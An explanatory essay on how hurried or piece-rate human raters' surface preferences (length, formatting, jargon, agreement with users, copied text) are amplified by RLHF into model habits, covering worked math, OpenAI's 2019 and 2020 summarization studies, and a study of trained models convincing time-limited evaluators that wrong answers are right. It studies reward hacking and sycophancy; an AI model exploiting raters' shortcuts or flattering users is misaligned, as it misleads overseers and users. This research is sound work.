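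Giving raters more time doesn't guarantee more checking. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, and the median lawyer spent 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer compared three documents in pairs, so at that pace they spent just under six minutes on all three, enough to read about 1,400 words at an average speed. In half the pairs, one document was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. The lawyers must often have skimmed, even though they were allowed much more time. The researchers suggest that the comparisons may have been quick partly because people relied on shortcuts such as favoring the longer document.

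High pay doesn't guarantee checking. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals $70 an hour, several times what most raters earn, to say whether an AI model had answered reasoning questions correctly. They had no piece rate to rush them. When the model was right, they said so 71% to 81% of the time. When it was wrong, they noticed 25% of the time for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Random guessing would have caught half. None of the answers exceeded 150 words, and the reasoning in the wrong ones contradicted the conclusion, so a careful reader could have caught them. The study had only seven wrong answers, so the differences between lengths may reflect which questions were hard.

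### People and machines without a wage

The strongest argument against blaming pay for raters' reliance on surface cues is that unpaid raters respond to them too. Chatbot Arena's voters have no fee, quota or vendor, yet they favor agreeable answers almost as much as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers do, and length and formatting also affect their votes. Stack Exchange visitors, also unpaid, upvote longer answers.

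In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The users who clicked were not rushing through a queue of tasks, and many presumably clicked because they liked what they read.

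Unpaid people can still be careless. In the effort model, people who vote on Arena or click a thumbs-up earn nothing by hurrying, but they also lose nothing by choosing a wrong answer. Their behavior shows that surface cues can influence people who aren't paid per rating, but not that these people would have voted the same way after checking.

Some AI judges share these preferences, even though they earn no wage and don't get tired. Singhal and colleagues trained one model with a normal reward model and another only to reach a target length. On WebGPT questions, a panel of simulated raters built from OpenAI's models preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the normally trained model. The judges did not reward length alone, however. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges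 preferred it only 48% of the time.

AI judges can also reward agreeing with users if a developer describes the goal badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the scores. Criteria that emphasized a value made the model wrongly agree with users about three percentage points more often than criteria that played the same value down. The researchers picked values likely to cause this, and emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased wrong agreement and sometimes reduced it.

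AI judges also favor long, confident answers, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears that hurry doesn't cause the same bias in human raters. The judges learned from human writing, and often from human ratings too, so they may have copied the bias from hurried raters.

### How much pay and speed could explain

The share of raters' preference that pay and speed could explain probably differs by cue, and any estimate has to combine studies designed for other purposes. For length, the listening experiment suggests that skimming accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the preference. The share could be higher, since listeners heard the answers but didn't check them, or lower if people find long recordings tedious.

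Pay and speed could matter more when an answer has a confident tone or a false date or citation, because a rater who looked up the claim would often change their mind. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had less than three minutes per pair and missed most of the errors that the researchers found. With more time and a reason to use it, they would catch some of those errors. The examples of the lawyers and the professionals on $70 an hour suggest that more time or money alone would help much less, because nobody penalized either group for mistakes.

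Pay and speed probably explain little of raters' preference for agreement with the user. The crowdworkers' overall preference for agreement was only two percentage points larger than the unpaid voters', and it was far smaller than the voters' when the user was in the wrong on a moral or personal matter. A developer that replaced its hurried raters with its own users might get a model that flatters more.

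## How does training turn a rater's shortcut into a model's habit?

Raters often have only a mild preference for surface cues such as length, but the scores of the reward model trained on the WebGPT ratings correlated with length much more strongly than the raters' judgments had. Training can strengthen a mild preference until a model acts on it in nearly every answer, as an example with invented numbers shows.

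Suppose a share h of a developer's labels comes from hurried raters, who rely on one surface cue, such as length. When only one of the two answers has the cue, they pick that answer 80% of the time, regardless of its quality. The rest of the labels come from careful raters, who pick the better answer 90% of the time and choose at random when the answers are equally good.

### The reward for a cue

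If two answers are equally good and one has the cue, hurried raters choose it 80% of the time and careful raters 50%. The share of all labels that go to it is

0.8h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.3h

If three labels in ten come from hurried raters, h is 0.3 and the answer with the cue wins 59% of the time. The reward model minimizes its loss by matching that share, so it scores the answer with the cue higher by log(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. Any h above zero gives the cue a positive reward, because the careful raters here choose by coin toss, which doesn't offset the hurried raters' lean toward the cue.

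When one answer is visibly worse, careful raters usually outvote those who take the shortcut. If the worse answer has the cue, careful raters choose it only 10% of the time, and its share of the labels is 0.1 + 0.7h, where h is the share of raters who take the shortcut. At h = 0.3 that is 31%, and the worse answer gets most of the labels only when h exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who checked the labels on clear cases would therefore find the raters mostly right, and could miss that they were also rewarding the cue.

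The clear cases are also where the developer needs raters least. When one answer is better but the careful raters can't tell which, as with chemistry they don't understand, they again pick at random. The answer with the cue then wins 59% of the time, even if it is wrong.

The reward model must give each answer a single number, and no set of numbers fits all these shares exactly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when labels come from a hidden mixture of rater types, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each would win against the others. Suppose the four kinds of answer (good or bad, with or without the cue) are equally common, and hurried raters toss a coin when both answers or neither has the cue. A bad answer with the cue then outranks a good one without it only when h exceeds 4/7, the same threshold as before. At h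 = 0.3, the best-fitting numbers give the cue a reward of about 0.43, slightly more than the 0.36 used below.

### Random clicking does less harm

As in the canal example, careless raters do less harm if they click at random than if they share a shortcut. The table shows how often the answer with the cue wins when every rater is careful, when 30% of labels come from raters who click at random, and when 30% come from raters who share a shortcut.

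| The answer with the cue is | All careful | 30% follow the cue | 30% click at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally good | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| worse | 10% | 31% | 22% |
| better | 90% | 87% | 78% |

When some raters click at random, the better answer wins 78% of the time instead of 90%, and its reward advantage falls from 2.20 to 1.27. This weakens the reward for quality, but the cue earns no reward, so training doesn't push the policy to produce it.

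Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones and tested how often the reward model picked the better of two answers. It was right 80% of the time with a quarter of the labels random and 72% with three-quarters random. Its accuracy fell close to guessing, at 53%, only when every label was random.

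Aouad and colleagues also added random errors, which reversed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The policy still improved with more data in roughly the same slow pattern. They found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, that means 500 times as many comparisons produce a gain about 40% larger.

Real raters' errors don't seem to be purely random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency among raters in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would rarely cause so many reversals. They attribute the problem partly to people giving answers without having a real opinion, but did not test whether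 hurry contributed.

### More raters of the same kind

Developers often ask several people to rate the same pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. The argument for this goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) sets out the proof that if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right with every two voters added.

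The arithmetic works equally well for any choice that voters make more than half the time, including the choice of an answer because it is longer. If three raters from the mixed pool judge two equally good answers, the chance that at least two of them choose the one with the cue is

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63

The majority vote raises the cue's share from 59% to 63% and its reward from 0.36 to 0.55. With five raters, the share is 67%. If a developer trains on every vote separately, the share stays at 59%, so extra raters neither strengthen nor remove the bias.

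Majority voting still helps on the clear cases. When the worse answer has the cue, three raters choose the better one 77% of the time, up from 69% for a single rater. But if hurried raters supplied 70% of the labels, the worse answer would win 59% of single votes, and a majority of three would choose it 63% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. Adding votes doesn't correct the error when circumstances the voters share make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right, but if those circumstances only add noise, voting still reaches the right answer, though more slowly.

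Raters who share habits also provide less information than the same number of independent raters would. *Odds Law* calculates that a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation among preference raters who work for the same vendor.

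*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* separates correlation from bias. In its model, a fraction f of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing an answer by δ, so that answer's overall share shifts by f × δ. The example has the same form, with f = h and δ = 0.3. The shift is the same whether or not the raters' errors are correlated, so hiring unconnected raters with the same habit would not reduce it. Correlation makes the shift harder to estimate.

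### From a small reward to a habit

A reward of 0.36 is small beside the 1.27 that a better answer earns, but its effect depends on how strongly the developer trains the policy against the reward model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the usual objective in an early OpenAI project. The policy should earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty of β times its distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. A small β lets the policy move further for the same reward. The ideal solution has a simple form:

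final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model uses the cue in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. Training multiplies those odds by e^(0.36/0.1), or about 37, which raises them to about 9 to 1. The trained model then uses the cue in about 90% of its answers.

| Share of labels from hurried raters | Cue wins between equals | Reward for the cue | Policy's use of the cue, β = 1 | Policy's use of the cue, β = 0.1 |
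|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.12 | 22% | 45% |
| 30% | 59% | 0.36 | 26% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 32% | 99% |

Even when only 10% of labels are hurried, the policy uses the cue more than twice as often as before. With a majority vote of three at h = 0.3, it would use the cue 98% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. It calculates that at 0.1, a policy trained on raters who split 80 to 20 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty at all (β = 0), even a 51 to 49 split would produce a policy that always gives the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues note that this can be useful when raters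 disagree because of random mistakes, since the policy ignores the noise. But the policy follows the majority just as closely when most raters chose an answer because they took the same shortcut.

The developer may see this as progress. If the same pool of raters compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, they would prefer the trained policy's about 56% of the time, although its answers are no better. That six-point gain over an even split is the simplest form of exploitability. Ziegler and colleagues warned early on that having the same raters judge a model trained on their ratings is "perilous", because the model has an incentive to exploit quirks in how those people label.

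### Why the cue comes first

A policy could get far more reward by giving better answers than by adding the cue. Whether it does so depends on how often it already gives better answers and how often it already adds the cue.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how fast a trait spreads. If the starting model shows the trait in a fraction p of its answers, early training changes that fraction by roughly

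p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / β

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model shows the trait about half the time, and close to zero when it almost never or almost always does. For the cue, p is 0.2 and the reward gap is 0.36, so p(1 − p) times the gap, before dividing by β, is 0.058. The reward gap for being right is larger, at 1.27, but if the starting model gets a hard question right only once in a thousand attempts, the same product is 0.0013, so the cue spreads more than forty times as fast.

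The training algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. Of a thousand attempts at the hard question, about 200 contain the cue and one is correct, so the algorithm has many chances to reinforce the cue and almost none to reinforce the correct answer.

In the ideal solution at β = 0.1, the reward for quality multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 314,000, so a policy that started out right one time in a thousand would eventually be right nearly every time. But if the correct answer appears only once in a billion attempts, the same multiplier raises its probability to only 0.03%, while the cue still reaches 90%. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled answers, so an answer that rare would probably never have come up. A model should therefore pick up surface cues soonest on questions it can't answer, which are often the hardest for raters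 to check.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on raters' comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, under these methods, smaller models and models that had to stay closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known experiments on training a policy too hard against a reward model are those of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stood in for people and smaller ones learned from its choices. As the researchers optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, but the true score, which came from the large model, first rose and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the true score followed the formula

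d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The true score peaks at d = a/2b. Beyond that point, further optimization makes the answers worse.

One paper uses answer length as an example of how this happens. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score length as always good. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer helps. The paper reports that policies had written very long answers when a short one would have been better. It also notes that labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a separate source of over-optimization that its experiments leave out. With hurried raters, the reward model's score could keep rising while true quality stayed the same.

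Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

A model then wrote many answers to each prompt, and only the one with the highest score was kept. Picking from more answers made the result more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the rest. The sign of the reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, as the theory implies.

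That experiment begins with finished reward models, so it can't show why they favored agreement. Shapira and colleagues' theory traces this preference to raters who favor agreement, but they did not test that by varying the raters. The worked example also leaves out their mathematical result that, under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. A trait can therefore spread even when its average reward is lower.

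*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models learn from raters' labels. In 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that trained several reward models, raters chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The reward models preferred structure 89.5% of the time, but on different pairs, in which an AI model had rewritten one answer to add structure. People who judged those rewritten pairs preferred structure about as often as the reward models did, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the reward models amplified the raters' preference.

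The results for jargon are stronger evidence. In the training data, raters chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time. On rewritten pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models favored it far more than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The same happened with vague answers. The five features the team studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

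Part of the explanation is that a reward model is consistent. At h = 0.3, raters pick the answer with the cue 59% of the time when quality is equal, because many of their choices are random. The reward model gives the answer with the cue a slightly higher score in 100% of these pairs. This probably helps explain why the WebGPT reward model followed length more closely than its raters did. If a reward model can't judge quality, for example because it hasn't learned when the Suez Canal opened, it has little besides the cue to base its score on.

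### Where the example could fail

Hurried raters might use opposite cues. If half of them prefer the longer answer and half prefer the shorter one because it is quicker to read, their choices cancel and training doesn't reward length. But the split has to be nearly even. If two-thirds prefer long answers and one-third prefer short ones, the longer answer still gets 53% of labels at h = 0.3, and the policy's use of length rises from 20% to 45% at β = 0.1.

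Cues don't cancel out just because they differ. If a third of the hurried raters go by length, a third by formatting and a third by confident tone, each cue brings a reward of about 0.12, so the policy can get about 0.36 by using all three in one answer.

Careful raters might also dislike the cue. The example assumes they choose at random between equally good answers, but they may prefer the shorter of two equally informative ones. If they chose the answer without the cue 63% of the time, they would cancel out the hurried raters' preference for the cue at h = 0.3. Raters who find headings useful would instead push the reward toward the cue, and the policy would then be learning something they value.

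A cue can earn a reward even when no raters are hurried. Suppose every rater is careful and picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Longer answers then win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of the labels, almost the same as with 30% hurried raters. A reward model that couldn't judge quality would learn to favor length from those labels too. So a developer can't conclude that the raters were rushed just because the reward model favors long answers.

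The 90% figure also depends on the scale of the rewards, because only r divided by β matters. Developers often rescale rewards before training. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, which could make a reward of 0.36 larger or smaller. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding the KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

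Developers can also train against a cue once they know about it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's mistake, which requires detecting such answers reliably. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra comparisons in which the answer with the cue loses. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell by 23 percentage points when the cue was vagueness, 17 when it was jargon, and only 3 when it was length. It rose by about 4 points when the cue was agreement with the user.

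## What happened when OpenAI changed the way its summary raters worked?

OpenAI used human ratings to train models to write summaries in 2019 and 2020. In 2019 the raters favored summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the models learned to copy. In 2020 OpenAI paid its raters by the hour, trained them and kept in touch with them, and the copying went away. No other published pair of projects comes closer to a before-and-after test of changing how raters work. But OpenAI changed much more than pay, and its 2019 results suggest that a different starting model would have removed most of the copying anyway.

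### Ratings in half an hour

The 2019 project, by Ziegler and colleagues, used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and raters supplied by Scale AI. A rater read a Reddit post or a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens (pieces of words), or about 375 words.

OpenAI collected most of these ratings while the summarization model trained, and retrained the reward model 19 times in a single run to keep up with the changing summaries. If the ratings fell behind schedule, training stopped until they arrived.

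Scale's raters therefore had to be quick. Ratings typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the summaries, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). A customer story, Scale AI's *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, puts the required pace at about 5,000 ratings an hour. A full-length text with its four summaries runs to nearly 600 words, which takes an average reader almost two and a half minutes. Scale would have needed about 200 people working at once for raters to read each text and its summaries once. Neither company has said how many raters there were. Here the speed requirement came from the developer, because OpenAI's training method needed fresh ratings.

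The schedule also weakened the checks on raters. Scale had no time for raters to review each other's work, so it relied on gold questions. A few trusted raters judged summaries written by the starting model, and Scale mixed the comparisons they agreed on into everyone else's work. As the policy's writing changed, the gold questions kept the starting model's style, so raters could tell them apart from ordinary comparisons. A rater who noticed could have been careful only on those. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's ratings, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

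An earlier version of the task asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped it partly because raters could get past the quality filter with simple strategies when most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8.

### The models learned to copy

After 60,000 comparisons, the model trained on Reddit posts copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and the one trained on news did so 98% of the time. The researchers then had raters compare these models' summaries with summaries produced in other ways, using three raters for each of 1,024 texts. The "supervised model" in the table learned only by imitating human-written summaries.

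| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model beat the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Trained model beat the supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| First three sentences of the text beat the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences of the text beat the trained model | 55% | 60% |

So the raters' favorite "summary" required no model. The researchers disagreed and considered the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point.

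OpenAI explained the result by saying that "labelers want to work as quickly as possible" and can do so by choosing whichever summary copies from the original. A rater can check a copied sentence by finding it in the original, but checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. Ziegler and colleagues wrote more cautiously that raters who mainly check for copying can work quickly. They inferred this from the outcome and report no timings or interviews that would confirm it.

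The researchers also offered a more innocent explanation. The instructions told raters to mark down summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying as a fault. The researchers checked the accuracy of 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each type of model. The trained models' summaries were accurate in 26 of the Reddit cases and 29 of the news cases, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model and 6 and 6 for the starting model. The supervised model often swapped names or ran separate facts together. A careful rater who followed the instructions would usually have picked the copied summary over the supervised model's. The shortcut explains more when the alternative was a human-written summary, since the researchers thought those were accurate.

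### A habit the researchers didn't share

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people made the same choice. In addition to the summarization models, they had trained models to continue passages from novels in a cheerful style, and raters from Scale picked the happiest of four continuations. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair of people | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
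|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On the cheerful continuations, raters agreed with researchers more often than with one another, as they would if they were randomly careless. But on the summaries, they agreed with one another more often than with researchers, as they would if they shared a habit that the researchers lacked. A shared habit does more damage in training than random carelessness (see the previous section).

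The evidence for this is thin. The researchers judged only 100 comparisons per task, and the margin of error on the rates of agreement between researchers and raters is about five points. The paper's main text also says that researchers and raters agreed on 46% of Reddit summaries, but the table in its appendix puts that rate at 38% and gives 46% as the rate between two raters. The main text probably took its figure from the wrong row. If the main text is correct, the sign of a shared habit disappears.

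The cheerful continuations are a useful control because the same vendor rated them under the same demand for speed. The researchers were pleased with the results after only 5,000 comparisons. Each continuation was about a sentence long, and people can tell at a glance whether a sentence is cheerful. Speed seems to have done little harm there, but more harm with summaries, where raters had to read a whole post to judge well.

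### How did Scale pay the 2019 raters?

Ziegler and colleagues describe the raters as freelancers and don't say how Scale paid them. They may not have known, since Scale didn't even tell its customers how much work it discarded.

In June 2019, three months before the study appeared, Scale AI published *Positive Externalities*, a set of interviews with some of its labelers in the Philippines, Venezuela, Egypt and Colombia. The labelers were grateful for the work, which is to be expected because the company chose which interviews to publish. One, a former bank employee in Egypt, said he had no monthly target and liked being paid for his "work and time", which could describe either a piece rate or an hourly wage.

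The African's *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that Remotasks, Scale's platform for labelers, arrived in the Philippines in 2017. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom* quotes a former employee of Scale's Philippine company, who said that freelancers there went from earning $10 per task on some projects to less than one cent. The drop came around 2021, so Scale was paying some workers by the task before then.

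This makes a piece rate likely for the OpenAI work, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's remark that raters wanted to work quickly also suggests a piece rate, because an hourly wage would have given them little reason to hurry. If Scale did pay by the piece, the incentives resembled those in the effort model with a $3 fee and weak checks, where not reading pays best.

### The hourly raters of 2020

Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 study also worked on its successor, by Stiennon and colleagues. They wanted to fix the mismatch between what they meant by a good summary and what the raters rewarded. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors on an hourly wage, some through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the rest through two vendors, Lionbridge and Scale. OpenAI kept the vendor it had used the year before, but now managed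 the raters itself on its own website.

New raters began with paid training, in which they compared summaries and sometimes learned immediately which one the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met OpenAI's minimum standards could then ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements with the researchers on video calls. About 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a common pool, so that the researchers could see whose judgments were diverging from the others'. The researchers fired the weakest raters.

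Raters also began reading the two summaries before seeing the Reddit post, and wrote down what each seemed to say. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues introduced this step because it brought out ambiguities that a rater who already knew the story would miss. It also makes the copying shortcut harder, since raters can't look for copied sentences in a post they haven't seen.

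The researchers collected ratings in large batches between rounds of training, so nobody was waiting half an hour for results. They report that the raters spent thousands of hours on the 64,832 comparisons in the training data. Even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, and 5,000 would mean more than four and a half.

### Closer agreement

The raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 2019 figures, because two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree half the time.

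A rough way to compare the two projects is to measure how far the raters' agreement with the researchers got from chance toward the researchers' agreement with each other. In 2019 it got (38 − 25) / (61 − 25), or 36% of the way, or 58% if the figure in the paper's main text is the right one. In 2020 it got (77 − 50) / (73 − 50), or 117%. Across the whole 2020 training set, agreement between raters and researchers averaged 73%, which works out to 100%. The two projects used different summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but there is little doubt that agreement improved.

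The 2020 raters' remaining mistakes also look mostly random. If two researchers agree on 73% of two-way choices and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 84% of the time. A rater who agrees with them 72% of the time must then be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher on 78% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote on comparisons that several people had rated, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%. However, a bias shared by raters and researchers would not show up in this calculation.

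Despite that gain, OpenAI usually bought only one rating per comparison so it could cover more comparisons. It also tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with its researchers, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. Both choices make sense if the errors were mostly random, since random errors do little harm to reward models.

### Copying stopped, but length crept in

Raters preferred the larger 2020 model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. After training on human ratings, that share fell from 49% to 46% for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one. In 2019, by contrast, training on ratings had consistently made the models copy more.

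The raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, which the models could exploit, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. After the researchers adjusted for length, the preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. The reward model seems to have favored length more than people did. When somebody improved a summary by shortening it, other raters recognized the improvement about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model did so only about two-thirds of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model did as well as the raters.

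Better ratings did not prevent the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues later studied with simulated raters. As OpenAI weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to their preferences. In one extreme case, the summary of a post by a man wondering if 28 was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and went on to include profanity. Even a hurried rater would not have approved that summary, so pay had little to do with the failure.

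### Everything else that changed

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | not stated, probably by the task | by the hour |
| Ratings collected | mostly during training, within about 30 minutes | in batches between rounds of training |
| Contact with raters | through Scale | direct, with training and feedback |
| Summaries per comparison | four | two |
| Size of model | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
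| Starting point for the main model | had not trained on summaries | had imitated human-written summaries |
| Human-written Reddit summaries | no length filter reported | 24 to 48 tokens |

The model that training started from may have mattered most for copying. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version starting from the supervised model, using ratings from the same vendor. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% for the main models. Training multiplies the odds of what a model already does, and the supervised model seldom copied. All the 2020 policies started from supervised models, so they would probably have copied much less than the main 2019 models even with the 2019 raters.

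The earlier raters preferred the copying model to the version that started from supervised training, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. But only 11 of that version's 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, so the raters had good reason to choose the copies. The larger models of 2020 probably made fewer mistakes when they paraphrased, so a rater who cared about accuracy had less need to choose copied text.

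### News and Reddit gave different answers

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on news articles, and included the first three sentences of each article as a competing summary. Their trained raters, who were paid by the hour, gave these copied openings an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summaries. This suggests that the earlier preference for copied openings did not come entirely from haste.

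The researchers suspected a mistake and went through 143 of the judgments. Raters had preferred the copied opening by three points or more in 20 cases, and the human-written summary by a similar margin in only 7. In 13 of those 20 cases the human-written summary had left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers decided the raters' judgments were reasonable. The copied openings were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, which was still slightly ahead.

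A year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had thought the human-written news summaries were better. So some of what they blamed on a shortcut at the time was raters noticing real faults in those summaries.

On Reddit posts, the 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but the 2020 raters scored such copied openings poorly. People rarely put the point of a Reddit post in its first three sentences, so a rater who read the whole post would notice what the opening left out. This contrast is the best evidence in either study that the 2019 raters weren't reading the posts properly.

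Even that comparison is imperfect, because the human-written summaries changed too. One post in the 2019 study is a long tribute to a singer, and its author's own summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Almost any sentence copied from the post would be a better summary. For the 2020 study, the researchers found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and this and other filters removed more than half of the candidate posts. Some of the 97% therefore reflected bad human summaries, but neither study allows an estimate of how much.

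Copying was a fair guide to quality. Among pairs of summaries by the smaller supervised model from 2020, raters chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers, who were in no hurry and weren't paid by the piece, did so 62% of the time.

### How much of the improvement was pay?

The researchers gave pay little credit for the improvement. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data was limiting their results, that collecting it during training had made it worse, and that they should collect it in batches instead. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues named two changes meant to improve the data, collecting it in batches and staying in closer contact with raters. They mentioned the hourly wage only in a footnote.

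OpenAI may have understated the importance of paying raters by the hour. Raters on a piece rate lose money when they write out what a summary seems to mean, read a chat room or join a video call, so OpenAI would have had to pay for these tasks separately or accept that raters would rush them. An hourly wage covers them automatically, and may have made the closer contact with raters possible. Raters still could not take as long as they liked, because OpenAI kept its minimum speed.

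The two studies support the conclusion that a package of changes that included hourly pay brought raters much closer to the researchers' judgment, and nothing in the results suggests that the hourly pay did harm. The studies don't show how much the same package would have achieved on a piece rate. OpenAI could have tested this fairly cheaply by paying half of its 80 contractors by the comparison for one batch, then checking whether that half agreed less with the researchers or leaned more toward long or copied summaries. Neither study reports such a test.

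## Do models trained on human approval fool raters who work against a clock?

A policy that learns to make wrong answers look right is harder to catch than the copied summaries of 2019, which OpenAI's researchers spotted easily. To test for this, Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, and presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. People approved more of the answers from after RLHF, including many more of the wrong ones, although accuracy had hardly improved. Another team later found serious faults in the training, so it is disputed how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF.

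### Two tasks with known answers

The first task was reading comprehension. The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset based on stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. For each question, Wen's team kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, chose one and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator saw the text, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right.

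In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs to solve competition problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, 34 on average.

For the reading task, the team hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial round. It dropped those who were very inaccurate, especially if they simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, it hired 20 computing and electronics students and kept ten. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one.

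The team used three reward signals. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier study, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

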